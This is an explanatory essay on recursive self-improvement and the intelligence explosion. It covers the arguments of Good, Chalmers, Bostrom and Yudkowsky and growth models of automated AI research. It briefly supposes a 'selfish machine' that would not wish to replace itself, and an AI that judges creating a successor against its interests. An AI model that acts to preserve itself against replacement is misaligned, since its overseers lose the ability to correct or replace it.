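# Recursive Self-Improvement and the Intelligence Explosion: Agents That Design Better Agents

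## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a repeated process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then do the next round of work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability that such a process might cause. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the classic argument that it would do so in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. For decades the argument concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. It now has practical relevance because, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, writes most of the company's code.

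### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. With its missing steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. Some machine far surpasses humans at all intellectual work.
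2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each one after it.
5. The gains do not fade from one machine to the next.

Good wrote down only the first three, and he passed quickly over an assumption in them. A machine that surpasses humans at design can design better machines than humans can. Since humans built it, it should be able to design something better than itself, if a better machine is possible. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered that there might be a "ceiling" to the intelligence of machines and judged it "odds on" that there is none. He had in mind a ceiling below gifted humans, which would have kept an ultraintelligent machine from ever existing. If the ceiling were instead just above the first ultraintelligent machine, that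 machine could exist but would have nothing better to design.

Good's paragraph does not say that the process repeats. In a 2026 paper on the mathematics of intelligence explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord calls this repetition implicit, which seems fair, since one better machine is hardly an explosion. Good also leaves out the premise that the gains do not fade, which matters more to the argument. Suppose a machine has an ability of 100 on some scale, its successor gains 10 points, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 120.

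In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treated it as an open question whether an AI that uses its improved thinking to improve its thinking further gets sustained returns. He illustrated the question with a uranium pile, whose behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns run out. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up growth of roughly the kind the world economy already has. In an explosion, the returns are far above the threshold that corresponds to k = 1. He added that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. The philosopher David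 Chalmers had already named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Six years before his 1965 paper, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* about having a good enough machine design a better one. In 1962 he described the procedure, which was to educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". By "explosive" he meant only that science would move far faster than ever before, a weaker claim than many later writers attach to the word. His predicted dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in a passage of the 1965 paper reproduced on organism.earth, he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. This counts against his estimate of how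 hard the first machine would be to build, but has no bearing on what would happen after someone built it.

### Learning, rewriting oneself and designing another

People tend to conflate three activities when they discuss machines that improve machines. An agent that learns changes its behaviour based on experience, but its learning procedure stays the same. An agent that modifies itself edits that procedure in its own source code. An agent that designs a successor writes another agent's code and may itself remain unchanged.

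The line between learning and designing is the easiest to blur, because training really does change a system. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* (2021), Samuel Allen Alexander compares this change to what happens when someone reads a book. The reader becomes, in a sense, a different human being, but nobody would say that the reader has designed a human being. Alexander uses "design" to mean that an agent writes the computer code for another agent, much as it might write the words of a poem.

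In a mailing-list post of 27 February 2002, replying to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky distinguished "weakly" from "strongly" self-improving processes. In the weak kind, which includes ordinary learning, an outside process of fixed power works on a growing store of material, much as human brains have worked on a growing culture without being altered by it. In the strong kind, the gains go back into whatever is doing the improving. He warned against using the history of human knowledge to predict the pace of a strongly self-improving process. Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, but the power of the brains producing it has stayed constant, so its history doesn't limit how slowly a strongly self-improving system might start or how fast it might later go.

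For software, there is little difference between rewriting oneself and designing a successor. An agent that copies its own code, edits the copy and runs it has designed a successor if the original keeps running, and has rewritten itself if someone switches the original off. Good still saw a practical difference. He wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and he proposed to avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. If each generation replaces most of the code, it is also hard to identify a "self" that has improved, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the word refers to. The answer matters less to Good's argument than it might seem, because the argument needs the ability to design to rise from round to round, regardless of who or what has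 it.

### What there is to design, and what counts as better

A designer can work on several parts of an AI agent. The learning rule is the formula that adjusts a model's internal numbers in response to errors or rewards. The architecture is the layout of the model, such as how its layers connect. The training code feeds in the data and runs the learning rule across thousands of chips. The scaffold is the program that turns a finished language model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a way of working. A claim that an AI has "designed a better agent" may therefore mean that it designed a new kind of neural network or that it wrote a page of better instructions.

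Ord notes that a new scaffold can take seconds to produce and a better way of training a large model can take months, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. He doubts that a system would improve much by repeatedly redesigning its scaffold while its model stayed the same, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at AI research.

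The word "agent" is also ambiguous. As Alexander points out, programmers use it both for the code that learns and for the trained model that the code produces. For example, people will say that an "RL agent" controls a camera if the camera runs on a model trained by reinforcement learning, even though the model no longer receives rewards or learns. Producing one more trained model may be a much smaller achievement than designing a learner that can acquire many skills.

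A "better" system can be more intelligent, meaning that it solves problems its predecessor could not solve at all, or it can do what its predecessor did faster or at lower cost. If a software improvement lets a model run on half the chips, its owner can run twice as many copies, which doubles the research labour without making any researcher more intelligent. Several recent mathematical models of the feedback loop measure AI by its efficiency, because intelligence is so hard to measure. Ord calls what they describe an efficiency explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AI could also put part of its effort into becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction about the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy run by scanned and copied human brains. Output in that model doubles in months, but nobody in it is smarter than the smartest existing human,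 and nobody tries to invent a smarter mind.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Much of the discussion concerns agents that learn by reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward. At each step the environment supplies an observation o and a number r, the reward, and the agent responds with an action a. In Alexander's formal version, an agent is a function π that takes the whole history so far, (o₀, r₀), a₀, …, (oₙ, rₙ), and returns the next action. An environment is a function μ that takes a history ending in an action and returns the next observation and reward. His example is an environment that poses sums and gives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The agent at first answers 1 + 1 with gibberish. Millions of turns later it answers 2 + 1 with 3 by luck and receives its first +1. After billions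 more turns it gets most sums right, though nobody told it what addition is. A good agent placed in front of a chessboard would learn chess the same way. Alexander asks whether an environment could reward an agent for designing agents.

### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 100, 110, 120, 130. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, as in 100, 110, 121, 133. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself keeps rising. In Ord's example, monthly gains of 10%, 20% and 30% raise 100 to 110, 132 and then about 172. Singular growth is an extreme case of this, in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

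In a common model, the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached, dI/dt = I^p, where I is capability and t is time. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and singular when p is above 1, meaning that capability goes to infinity at a finite time. For p = 2 and a start at 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, and goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular, although this equation has no such case. Under dI/dt = I log I, capability grows as the exponential of an exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects intelligence to actually go to infinity. The models are supposed to fit for a while and then break down.

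Progress can also become much faster without changing the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's progress. This would not be an explosion as these equations define it, but Ord thinks it would carry many of the same dangers.

### The phrase "recursive self-improvement"

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" comes from Yudkowsky's early writing, though sources date it differently. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dates it to 2007, when the relevant essay was printed in a book. The 2002 text of that essay, Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, already uses the phrase in its abstract and in its definition of a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. Ord credits a work by Yudkowsky from 2001. The phrase therefore dates from 2002 at the latest,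 but the idea appears in his writing before that. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, used the terms "seed AIs" and "self-enhancing intelligences". Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called for building, by 2010 and preferably by 2005, an AI that would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself, and then use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again.

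Good had pictured one machine designing the next, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a single program working on its own code. Yudkowsky's 2002 essay is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages, and he described recursive self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

In 2026, "recursive self-improvement" has both a strict and a loose meaning. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." It describes a separate scenario in which AI does most of the development while humans choose the research directions and judge the results. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic piece, allows both meanings elsewhere. Cunningham quotes him on a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, and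 a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in AI companies' productivity. Ord uses the term most broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where the AI builds an entirely new system, and cases where the gains soon peter out.

Recursive self-improvement has plainly begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun. Ord's definition is more useful for thinking about Good's argument because it describes a mechanism without assuming what the mechanism will lead to.

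### Necessary, and sufficient?

An intelligence explosion may not need agents that design agents. Good thought that science could take off without them. He wrote in 1962 that if machines reached a ceiling, the main hope of an "explosive" development would lie with "specially bred men and women". A less exotic possibility is that AI systems write the code, run the experiments and make the chips cheaper, each speeding up part of the work, while humans still put the parts together and no system designs a whole successor.

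Agents that design better agents are not necessarily enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In the line of machines that gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, every machine designs a better one, but the line stalls below 120. An explosion also requires that the gains hold up as the easy improvements run out, that the rounds follow one another quickly, and that the designers have enough computing power to find out which of their designs work.

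## The case that designing better machines feeds on itself

Good argued in a single sentence that a machine able to design machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spelled out the premises of the same argument, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they reject.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

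1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the qualifier "absent defeaters", which allows for obstacles such as wars and bans. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

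The conclusion follows from the premises by simple logic, so the argument depends on whether the premises are true. Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. He argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, because beyond some point a more faithful copy is no smarter. Machine learning is a better candidate, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm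 and extend the training. AI has in fact come from machine learning, which favours the premise. Humans could reach AI+ by extending their own method, so this step does not require machines to do the designing.

The third premise comes from Good, and it has machines designing their successors. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some margin. If that makes AI₁ a correspondingly better designer, it can build an AI₂ that surpasses it by a similar margin, AI₂ can build AI₃, and so on until the series reaches AI++. Most of this follows from definitions and mathematical induction. But the step from "more intelligent" to "correspondingly better at design", called the proportionality thesis, is an empirical guess. Chalmers considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

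His formal version gives every system two scores. G measures its intelligence, and G′ is the highest G of any machine it could design. Suppose human designers have a G of 100 and a G′ of 110. The best machine they can build is 10% more intelligent than they are, so by the thesis its own best design is at least 10% better than theirs, with a G of at least 121. The next machine scores at least 133. At this rate, the 49th generation passes 100 times the human score, which Chalmers offers as a possible threshold for superintelligence.

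Chalmers's argument also needs humans to be at a "takeoff point", able to build something more intelligent than themselves. Otherwise, each generation could be worse than the last even if design ability were proportional to intelligence. If humans at 100 could build at best a machine at 90, that machine could build at best one at 81.

### When the gains shrink

Suppose instead that the first gain is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. After three generations the line is 18% above its start, and it never rises more than about 21% above it, however many generations follow. This line differs from the one that reached 117 times its start only in that its gains shrink.

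Halving is a severe case, but a gentler decline can be nearly as bad. Suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number, giving 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Intelligence would then eventually pass any level, but the total gain after fifty generations would be only 56%, and a hundredfold gain would take about 60 billion billion generations.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he doubts they would set in early. He thinks a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. His evidence is that a relatively small difference in ability seems to explain why Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person designs nothing important. This shows that a little more ability can matter enormously when a problem is ready to be solved. But the thesis also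 requires that there always be another such problem, and Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find.

A better defence is that Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system that can keep producing its own type, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which is about fifty at a 10% gain per generation. A ceiling on intelligence would not defeat this argument if it were far above human level. Shrinking gains would not make the matter harmless either, since a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects.

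Percentage gains also depend on the scale used. If the scores in the successful line are replaced with their logarithms, 100, 110, 121 becomes 2, 2.041, 2.083. The machines are the same, but the steady 10% gains become gains of about 2.07%, then 2.03%, and keep falling. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one on which it fails, and he asks for a measure that fits intuitive judgments of intelligence. That is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test until somebody specifies what the numbers measure.

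Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence. It needs some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. It also needs other capacities that people care about to rise along with the first. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, considered this version more plausible than one about intelligence. It is also easier to check, because people can measure how well a program writes programs. But it requires a further empirical guess, that better programming brings better science or strategy with it. Chalmers makes this requirement less strict by noting that the programmer need not have the other abilities itself, so long as it can build systems that do.

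Chalmers defines a defeater as something that prevents a system from using an ability it has. Some defeaters are situational, such as a disaster or a lack of energy or money. Others are motivational: governments might forbid the work, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor is not in its interests. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. He kept the definition narrow because the argument would be almost trivially true if anything that stops an explosion counted as a defeater. He admits that resources blur the line between lacking an ability and being unable to use it. Suppose a machine could design a better successor only if it had ten times as many chips. If the shortage of chips counts as a defeater, the argument survives, but if it means that the machine lacks the ability, the argument fails, even though the outcome is the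 same.

The argument therefore shows at most that designing better agents is sufficient for an intelligence explosion under the stated conditions. Chalmers did not think it was necessary. He thought drugs, genetic changes or brain implants might let each enhanced generation of people find further enhancements, although he expected their biological core to limit how far this could go. He also thought the process could start with an AI far below human level if it could improve itself or design something significantly better, though he knew of no clear example.

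### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Chalmers's induction counts generations and includes time only through a side assumption about faster hardware. In *Superintelligence* (2014), by contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the amount of competent design effort applied to the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

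The formula separates two effects that the proportionality thesis treats as one. A more intelligent system may be a better designer, which raises O, but the next improvement may be harder to find, which raises R. Gains stay proportionate only if the ratio of O to R grows at least as fast as intelligence.

Bostrom describes two phases. In the first, human engineers and the wider world supply most of the effort. In the second, which begins at a point he calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so any gain in capability brings a proportional gain in the effort going into the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially. The table shows what happens under other assumptions when the system does all its own improving and O equals I. In every row, intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1, so all five systems begin at the same speed.

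| Recalcitrance as intelligence (I) rises | Kind of growth | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, as 1/I | Singular (infinite at time 1) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Rises, as √I | Between linear and exponential | 4.3 | 18 |
| Rises, as I | Linear | 9 | 99 |
| Rises, as I² | Slower than linear | 49.5 | about 5,000 |

The system works on itself in every row, but only the top two rows give the kind of growth people usually call an explosion. Even exponential growth may be slow. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

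In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) considered the case where optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, and found that growth eventually becomes close to linear. He expected recalcitrance to rise because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. His claim that Bostrom does not mention this possibility is unfair. Bostrom says that recalcitrance may rise again once engineers have removed the worst inefficiencies from an emulated brain, and that a fast takeoff could still happen despite a moderate rise if optimization power grew quickly enough.

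Bostrom gets his most dramatic numbers by assuming that recalcitrance falls. Suppose that a constant outside effort has been doubling a system's intelligence every 18 months. Because the absolute gains grow while the effort stays constant, the formula implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If the system then adds its own effort, equal to the outsiders' at the start and rising in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes dI/dt = aI(1 + I), where I is measured in units of the starting level and a is (ln 2)/18 per month. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7, and the curve reaches infinity at 18 months. As MIRI notes, Bostrom described the equations as "intended for illustration only" and expected physical limits to interrupt the growth.

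Nobody disputes the mathematics, which is deductive. The empirical guess is in recalcitrance, R, and Benthall complained that Bostrom gave no units for it. Without units, the formula is nearly true by definition, since some value of R will fit any history of effort and progress. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) tries to improve on this by stating conditions for runaway growth that people could check against measured power use, data bandwidth and benchmark scores.

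Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance could be low around human level. A single missing insight might hold a project back for years, so that the system leaps past human level once someone finds it. Or a system might contain a general reasoner that is improving steadily but is still worse than the specialized tools beside it. Its progress would be invisible until it overtook them, and then the whole system would start to improve at the reasoner's pace. These scenarios are grounds for thinking low recalcitrance is possible, but not for estimating how probable it is. Bostrom himself concluded that the difficulty of improving the algorithms is hard to predict.

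He thought the case stronger for two other sources of improvement, content and hardware. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at enormous speed could master everything in the Library of Congress within weeks and become, in his terms, at least weakly superintelligent. More hardware would let its owners run more copies, or run the same copy faster.

Nobody in these examples designs a better agent, so on Bostrom's account a rapid rise in capability does not require agent design. He expected a machine to gain from reading only if it had not already absorbed the library on its way to human level. Language models learn from such text, so they already have much of that gain. A gain from hardware is still available, but Bostrom warned that scaling up a program costs far more if it already needs a supercomputer than if it runs on a PC.

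### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A year before Bostrom's book came out, Yudkowsky asked what evidence could show how hard the next improvement will be. He called the quantity at issue the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using what it already has to get more. Reinvestment includes rewriting one's own code and writing a successor, but also designing a better chip factory or earning money to rent servers, so he too allows for an explosion in which agent design plays only a part.

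The pessimistic case in his paper starts with the fact that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself then gets back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return (in natural logarithms) is 6.908. Adding that return to the original 1,000 and putting the total back into self-improvement raises the return only to 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing, which is the "fizzle" in Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile.

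Two processes with the same return per generation (k) can differ in speed by a factor of more than a thousand. In the Chicago pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. With these late neutrons, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Without them, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so growth had to wait for them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

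For an AI, better code and rented servers would bring gains quickly, like prompt neutrons, while a new chip factory would bring them slowly, like delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to prefer the quick investments even if each brought only a small gain, because gains of 0.1% an hour compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year. His evidence that the return for AI is high comes mainly from human evolution.

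### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky argued that if each step in intelligence were much harder than the one before, the fossil record should show evolution slowing down. He saw no sign of this, since *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*.

Brain size gives him a second clue. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would have favored saving the energy, and brains would have shrunk. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So as the brain's "algorithms" improved, running them on a bigger brain must have become more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

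He then notes that after natural selection built *Homo erectus*, it did not use that species' intelligence to choose the next mutations. If a blind process of constant power made steady progress, a designer whose power grows with its own progress should accelerate.

One objection is that selection on brains probably intensified once hominids began to compete mainly through their wits, which could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection intensified but answers with a limit from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is 875 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had dwindled, most mutations would have vanished and evolution would have stalled.

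This answer is good for fitness but weaker for intelligence, because a slightly cleverer hominid may win many more mates or allies without being much better at solving problems. Yudkowsky recognises this gap but considers it too small to save the theory of falling returns. Another difficulty, which he lists among the open questions, is how much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from better individual brains and how much from the one-time gain of being able to accumulate knowledge across generations. We can infer little from a one-time gain about what the next improvement would bring.

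The argument also has to extend from evolution to engineering, and from apes to machines beyond humans. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should have an easier time than evolution did because they can plan ahead. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, since half a wheel is useless. He adds that he knows of no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above human level. But hominid fossils are evidence only about progress up to human intelligence. For progress beyond it, which is what an intelligence explosion requires, his case rests on a presumption of smoothness and a general impression from psychology that human minds are far from the best possible design.

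Robin Hanson rejected this way of arguing. He preferred to extend measured growth curves, and he distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that the measured curves depend on who is doing the work. Computer chips have improved at a regular pace with human engineers, but engineers who thought a million times faster would live through a year in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if they still needed 18 months for the next generation of chips. He is surely right that the old curve would not survive such a change, but that does not show what the new one would look like. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

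### How capable the first designer must be

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses every human at everything. Yudkowsky considers this sufficient but "far more than necessary". Natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to do computer science, though it took perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI much less intelligent than a computer scientist might therefore succeed by testing many more designs than a scientist could and choosing them less blindly than evolution did. But AI systems might also be no better than chance at redesigning AI until they can do real computer science, just as mice would probably be no better than chance at redesigning mice.

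He sets an upper limit on the starting point by imagining many fast-running copies of an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, all working on AI. If they could not design anything better than themselves, neither could humans. His own estimate was well below this limit and well above today's automatic code optimizers, which do not begin runaway self-improvement when programmers run them on themselves.

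From this he predicted that a self-improving system left to itself would either get stuck or break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range of cases in between where it improves slowly and steadily. AI systems that write most of their makers' code while humans choose the direction are neither stuck nor growing rapidly, but they don't contradict the prediction, because it covers only systems without outside help.

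Yudkowsky expected a single project to break through first, but he did not rule out an alternative in which AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements. Each system would then get most of its progress from all the others and from published research. The AI economy as a whole could have high returns on reinvestment even though no single system could take off alone.

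## The case that the loop runs through the whole of AI research

Yudkowsky allowed that an AI economy might take off as a whole even if no single system in it could. Some researchers now argue similarly that an intelligence explosion could begin if AI systems took over the ordinary work of AI companies, such as writing code, preparing data and running experiments. In their view, this would not require an ultraintelligent machine or a program that rewrites itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), presents it as a month-by-month scenario.

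### A workforce that grows with its own results

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop with two parts. AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. On this account, agents design their successors the way engineers at a company design an aircraft, with each working on a small piece and none needing to understand the whole.

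The AI workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. By their rough count, hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software, most of them not on the most advanced systems. The comparison assumes that one copy does as much as one good researcher, which may be wrong at first. If a system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people.

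As long as there are research tasks that AI cannot do, humans remain part of the process and can spend all their time on those tasks. The argument for runaway growth starts once AI systems can do every task in AI research and development. That is a demanding condition, but less demanding than Good's, since a system can match AI researchers at their job without surpassing everyone at everything.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.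 Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, progress continues at a constant pace, because the workforce doubles too.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

The general version of this example comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed an equation for technological progress:

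dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises output by only about 50%. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is 0.5, doubling A multiplies the absolute rate of progress by about 1.4, so the percentage rate falls by about 30%, which reflects the idea that easy discoveries come first.

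With a fixed number of human researchers and φ at 0.5, each doubling of technology takes about 41% longer than the last. Technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially, which Jones attributes to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

AI changes the equation because it makes labour depend on technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a unit of computing power yields, and let C be the computing power that runs AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A. As Ord shows, putting this into Jones's equation gives

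dA/dt = c C^λ A^(λ+φ)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation dI/dt = I^p again, with p = λ + φ, so growth is faster than exponential when λ + φ > 1. If φ < 1, that condition is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which equals λ/(1 − φ) when research effort grows at a steady rate.

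Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for three values of φ, assuming λ = 0.6, constant computing power and a first doubling that takes one year.

| φ | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 7% longer | 14 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | About 15 years |
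| 0.7 | 2 | 19% shorter | 4.7 years | About 5 years |

The first two rows are on opposite sides of the threshold, but three doublings take 3.2 years in the first and 2.8 in the second. Someone with a few years of noisy data could easily mistake one for the other.

Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. An r of 2 could come from λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.7, as in the table, or from λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. In the second case each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity after 3.4 years instead of 5.3.

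Some of this behaviour comes from the choice of a power law, in which diminishing returns are equally severe at every scale and so can slow A's growth but never stop it. Ord calls this a by-product of the simple form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of its hardware, but they see no reason for those limits to be just above the first systems that can automate AI research. A different form could also remove the infinity. Ord gives the example of dI/dt = I log I, which would apply if each AI researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. The power-law equation also assumes that each improvement takes effect immediately, although a new model takes time to train.

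### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because the equation is the same whoever does the work. For technology to grow at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ), which happens when A grows r times as fast as L. So r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional test. If algorithm quality has grown faster than research inputs, the feedback loop should be explosive once AI does the research.

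Efficiency is easier to measure than research effort. Researchers pick a level of performance, such as a given accuracy at recognising images, and track how much computing power it takes to reach it. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The usual proxy for research effort is the number of researchers in the field. The first five estimates below are from Epoch AI, and the last is from Eth and Davidson.

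| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Its range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion. The range should be wider if the number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort. The last figure is the weakest. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

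Another limitation of the image recognition estimate is that it measures the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Training and running models have often become more efficient together, and a company can use more efficient training to build a more capable model, but the estimate does not directly measure the feedback.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates. They think r could be up to twice as high once they count scaffolds, fine-tuning and faster ways of running models, and perhaps twice as high again once they count new capabilities. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past gains came while computing power was growing quickly and researchers could run more and larger experiments every year. None of these adjustments comes from a measurement,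 and each is large enough to move an estimate across the threshold of 1, so it remains unclear which side the true value is on. Eth and Davidson call a software-only explosion "at least decently likely" and say they cannot be confident either way.

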